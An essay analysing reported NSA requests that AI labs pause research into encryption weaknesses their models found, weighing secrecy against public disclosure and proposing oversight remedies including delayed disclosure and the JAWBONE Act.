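Officials did not describe the danger consistently. The NSA warned of "a significant threat" in its notice, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both can be true, because adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A medical record sent today might be safe this year and readable in 2030. But a hospital manager who read both warnings would not have known how quickly to act.

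On December 5 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and did not mention a pause, but they cited the argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This suggests that someone may have asked them to slow down.

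The NSA disputed the reports three days later. It told Axios that it "is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and that it was working with the labs to protect them from foreign spies while also advancing research (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The quoted denial doesn't address whether the NSA asked three companies to pause one line of research. An agency could make that request and still believe that it was not slowing down technology.

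Outsiders therefore have to weigh an agency's careful wording against anonymous sources. The sources seem more credible on the main point, that the government had asked for a pause, because the New York Times, Reuters and Axios all reported it. Altman also said on a podcast that the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research.

### Reasons for secrecy

Officials have a good reason to keep a request like this one secret. A mathematician who knows that a problem has a solution will work on it much harder. If the NSA had publicly asked three labs in October to stop studying encryption, it would have shown every foreign intelligence service where to direct its computing power.

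Even December's vague warnings revealed some of this. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing and couldn't share all the details yet. But according to Tsai, he advised people to assume the problem affected anything that used RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, another common method. That was still a hint, even though it covered much of the internet.

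A hint to attackers has to be weighed against the time it gives defenders. Suppose organizations need 12 months to replace their encryption, and rivals would discover the attack in 18 months on their own, or in as few as 14 with a hint.

| When officials warn the public | Defenders finish | Rivals can attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Month 12 | Month 14 at the earliest | Safe, with at least two months to spare |
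| After six months | Month 18 | Between months 14 and 18 | Exposed for up to four months |
| Never | Not before the attack | Month 18 | Exposed until they notice |

These figures are invented, and they leave out the messages adversaries are already storing, which make any delay more harmful. Secrecy works much better when a few companies can fix a flaw for everyone, as software makers often do before announcing a bug. Encryption is harder to fix that way because thousands of organizations have to replace their own.

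Officials could also have pushed for the replacement without giving any hint. The government already wanted organizations to prepare for quantum computers, and the NSA's existing plan had a deadline of January 1, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Officials could have campaigned loudly for that deadline from the summer onward without mentioning AI. They would have withheld part of the truth, but banks and hospitals would have had several more months to prepare.

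The fear of panic is another reason for secrecy. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost a lot of its value after the December 2 announcement, according to Geo News. That fall wasn't necessarily panic, because an asset is worth less if the mathematics protecting it may be weaker than buyers thought. While the secret lasted, people at the labs and in the government knew something that would move the market. Nobody has reported that any of them traded on it, but the temptation to do so grows the longer a secret is kept and the more people are briefed.

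Secrecy may also make companies more candid, since a developer will more readily report an alarming result to an agency that won't immediately publicize it. Yet a pause may hurt a company more than bad publicity. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months of research, at a time when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. A company that expects to lose two months whenever it reports a discovery has a reason to report the next one later, or to look less hard for it. Officials who want candor therefore need to keep reports confidential and limit what they ask for in return.

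### What openness would have changed

Nobody outside the talks could challenge the request until it leaked. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian then told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. He may underestimate how much computing power the work needs and how few foreign companies have it. But it would have helped the NSA to hear the objection in October, before the labs stopped.

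Secrecy also made it hard to treat the companies equally. If Reuters' sources are right about the dates, Anthropic stopped some weeks before Google. The reports don't say whether officials approached Meta or xAI. A company that receives a private request can't easily check whether its rivals received the same one, so it may suspect that it is falling behind for nothing.

Courts can't review a request that nobody knows about. Even after a leak, an outsider would struggle to establish standing, because the labs could say they paused for their own reasons.

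Finally, the strongest argument for public warnings is that they give everyone the same time to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now, but they will now do it in the first half of 2027. They could start planning as soon as they understood what they had found. A small hospital had to wait until December 2 to start, much as it had waited for news of Mythos in April.

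Secrecy seems to extend well beyond cryptography. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He named no models and cited no legal power. He compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". He thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to attack the best models in tests and to handle an encryption crisis.

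He may well be right about the NSA's skill, but an agency can be the best tester in the government without having the authority to reject anything. The public can't tell whether officials rejected models or developers withdrew them after seeing the NSA's results. If officials rejected them, they were doing in secret what the president had disclaimed in Executive Order 14409. If developers withdrew them, the government wasn't licensing models.

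This uncertainty is unfair to careful companies too. When OpenAI halted a model's rollout in September, it cited its own safety concerns, and there is no evidence that officials were behind the decision. But people who know that the government secretly holds back models will wonder whether officials were behind every delay, and a company that chose caution on its own will get less credit.

### Withholding results or stopping research

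Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, distinguishes disclosing dangerous discoveries responsibly from slowing discovery itself, a distinction missing from the NSA's reported request. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination between AI labs, security agencies and researchers, and considers responsible disclosure essential, especially when defenders need time to understand and fix the problem. But she objects to slowing discovery. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that a mathematical result will stay inside one country or a handful of labs.

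Anthropic has published some findings about encryption and withheld others. On November 30 it published AI-assisted findings about lattice-based cryptography, one of the main foundations of the post-quantum replacements for current encryption. The new attack would need an astronomically large quantum computer to threaten today's systems, so publishing it helped researchers with almost no benefit to criminals. The weaknesses described in the joint statement are unrelated to those findings and affect encryption that people rely on now. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to them and will not publish their methods.

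Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. But her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and Soghoian makes much the same point.

The intelligence officials' fear of theft is a harder objection for her to answer. She argues that adversaries will make the discoveries on their own, but the officials worried that China would get them sooner by stealing them. If the labs' security was poor, a pause could have protected the public by leaving China nothing new to steal, even though Chinese researchers would eventually have reached the same result.

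That reasoning supports a short pause while the labs improve their security. The two companies say they have since tightened security around their most capable models, which may have removed some of the reason for the pause. An open-ended pause is much harder to defend, because it uses up the American lead without making anyone's data safer. No end date for the cryptography pause has become public.

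The NSA is considering going further. Its proposals, according to Geo News, include security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look for the agency at any significant code-breaking result. A first look could fit Goldwasser's approach if it delayed publication by a few weeks. The clearances would restrict who may do the research. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, and one of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and be unable to read it.

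Reuters could not determine whether the NSA intended its proposals as formal requirements, or who would enforce them. The agency had shown them to AI companies, but the public learned of them from anonymous sources. Altman said that who sees what, and when, was a decision "the government correctly has decided they get to make". The government has a strong claim to control information about code-breaking, but an agency does not gain a legal power by deciding that it has one. The last American attempt to restrict encryption on this scale, in the 1990s, failed.

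### The unpublished framework

The White House had less reason to keep its voluntary framework for testing frontier models secret. It finalized the framework in August but had still not published it in September, as CBS News reported.

Parts of such a framework could reasonably stay secret. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to do well on them, and foreign governments could learn what American officials fear most. But the June order already dealt with this by classifying the tests and treating the framework as a separate task. A framework can explain who decides, how long a decision takes and how a developer can object without revealing the test questions.

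Publishing the procedure would not have helped an attacker, but it would have helped many other people. A startup outside the talks could have learned how to prepare. Organizations hoping for early access could have seen how officials choose "trusted partners". Readers of Axios' December report could have checked whether officials followed their own procedure when they rejected or pulled back the models it described. A company that believed it had been treated unfairly could have cited the text, even though the order gives it no right to sue.

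The framework might be embarrassing for reasons unrelated to security. It might require more than the public order suggests, or contain so little that it hardly constrains officials. VandeHei found it "not entirely clear" why the administration keeps its heavier regulation of models hidden. Without a better explanation, it is reasonable to be more suspicious of secrecy about a general procedure than of secrecy about a particular weakness.

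### Remedies that allow some secrecy

Congress could force more disclosure without making officials reveal dangerous findings.

| Remedy | What it would do | Would it have covered the NSA's request? |
|---|---|---|
| Public log | List official requests to developers soon after officials make them | Only if it included intelligence agencies, and then probably only as a number |
| Delayed disclosure | Publish each request after a fixed period | Yes, if Congress wrote the rule to cover requests about research |
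| Reports to Congress | Tell a few members in secret | Probably, under existing law on intelligence activities |
| Inspector general | Let an internal watchdog examine the records | Yes, because the NSA has one |
| JAWBONE Act | Allow lawsuits over coercion and disclose some official contacts | Probably not |

An immediate public log would work well for most safety requests. If officials had logged their objection to wider access to Mythos, other organizations would have known why they were waiting. A log would work badly for requests about cryptography, because an entry about encryption would itself be a hint. The law on national security orders for customer data offers a partial precedent. Since 2015, it has let companies publish the number of orders they receive in broad bands, such as 0 to 499. Similar bands for AI requests would show roughly how often officials make them, but not whether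 any were justified.

Delayed disclosure fits the NSA's request better. Officials would write down what they asked for, why, which companies they asked, and when the request would expire. They would have to publish the record after, say, 90 days, unless a judge agreed that publishing it would still be dangerous. If the NSA asked Anthropic to pause in October, the record would have come out in January. The press reported such a request about a month before that. Since this kind of secret may leak anyway, officials would lose little by agreeing to a publication date, and the public would get a document instead of conflicting anonymous accounts.

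The written record would be useful even before publication. An official who has to give a reason and an end date may notice that he has neither. The companies could also show the record to their boards, and each could learn from it whether its rivals had received the same request.

The law already provides some oversight. The president must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of intelligence activities, and an NSA request to protect code-breaking research probably counts as one. Committee members can ask whether the danger is real and whether the pause should end. But they can't discuss classified answers with outside cryptographers, who are best able to tell them if the NSA is mistaken. Requests from CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, might not reach those committees.

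The NSA's inspector general can read classified files and interview the officials involved, so he could settle whether the agency asked for a pause. But he would normally review the matter after the fact, and his independence is limited because a president can remove him. Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025. The White House has no inspector general who could have examined its request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

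### The JAWBONE Act

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, unveiled a bill against jawboning in June 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, approved it on September 16, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). The bill still needed votes in the full Senate and the House before the current Congress ends in early January.

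A bipartisan Senate bill would let people sue federal agencies and officials who unlawfully coerce, or try to coerce, private intermediaries into suppressing protected speech. These intermediaries include social media platforms, broadcasters and providers of AI systems, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning*. The institute supports the bill and stresses that officials could still speak, persuade and enforce the law. McKinney's *A New Bill Takes Aim at Government Pressure* (2026) reports that the bill would also create a system for disclosing what the government tells these companies about their users' expression. Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026) mocked some of the bill's premises but judged its text "not bad".

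The disclosure system may matter more than the right to sue, because a record of officials' messages could show that a request led to a particular deletion, which the *Murthy* plaintiffs couldn't prove.

Neither part fits the NSA's reported request well. The agency wanted companies to stop their own research, and such a request is not obviously a communication about what users say. Nobody has reported a threat either, although the NSA had urged export controls on Anthropic earlier in the year, and the company very likely remembered that. The consultation over "what to disclose and when" comes closer to speech, because it affected what Anthropic and OpenAI published. But both companies say they support holding back the details, so they are unlikely to sue.

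The bill is more relevant to what the NSA may do next. Suppose the agency privately pressed OpenAI to stop answering mathematicians' questions about weaknesses in RSA, and hinted at export controls if it refused. A mathematician could argue that officials had coerced an AI provider into suppressing her research, which is much closer to the harm the bill describes. The government would reply that it was limiting a code-breaking tool, and a court would have to decide whether her conversation with the model was speech. But if the NSA's contacts with OpenAI stayed classified, she might never find out why the model had stopped answering.
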